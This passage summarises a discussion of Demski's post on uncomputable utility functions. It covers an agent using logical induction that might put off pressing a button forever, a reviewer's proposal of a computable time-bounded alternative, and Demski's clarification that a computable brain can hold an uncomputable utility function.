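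The error is more serious when the agent controls the button. Demski notes that if waiting has some benefit, an agent that uses logical induction could wait forever. Suppose each day of delay earns it an extra 0.1. If the agent is confident that it will eventually press the button, it prefers to wait today, and tomorrow it can make the same choice for the same reason. Its confidence would be mistaken but coherent, like a belief in nonstandard numbers. Demski considers this a possible alignment problem and asks what feedback would prevent a system from making the mistake.

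The reviewer also doubted that agents need uncomputable utilities, and argued that researchers should first understand the computable case thoroughly. For instance, a designer could count only button presses within the first thousand days. A program can check that in finitely many steps, and an agent that cares enough about the button can't put off pressing it forever. But this changes the goal, because pressing the button on day 1,001 would then be no better than never pressing it.

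Demski later explained that he had combined several arguments in one post. To make decisions, an agent only needs to estimate the values of the events it is considering. Those estimates can be computable even if the utility function that would justify them is not, so a computable brain can have an uncomputable utility function. People often assume otherwise, which seems natural if the brain has to evaluate complete worlds.
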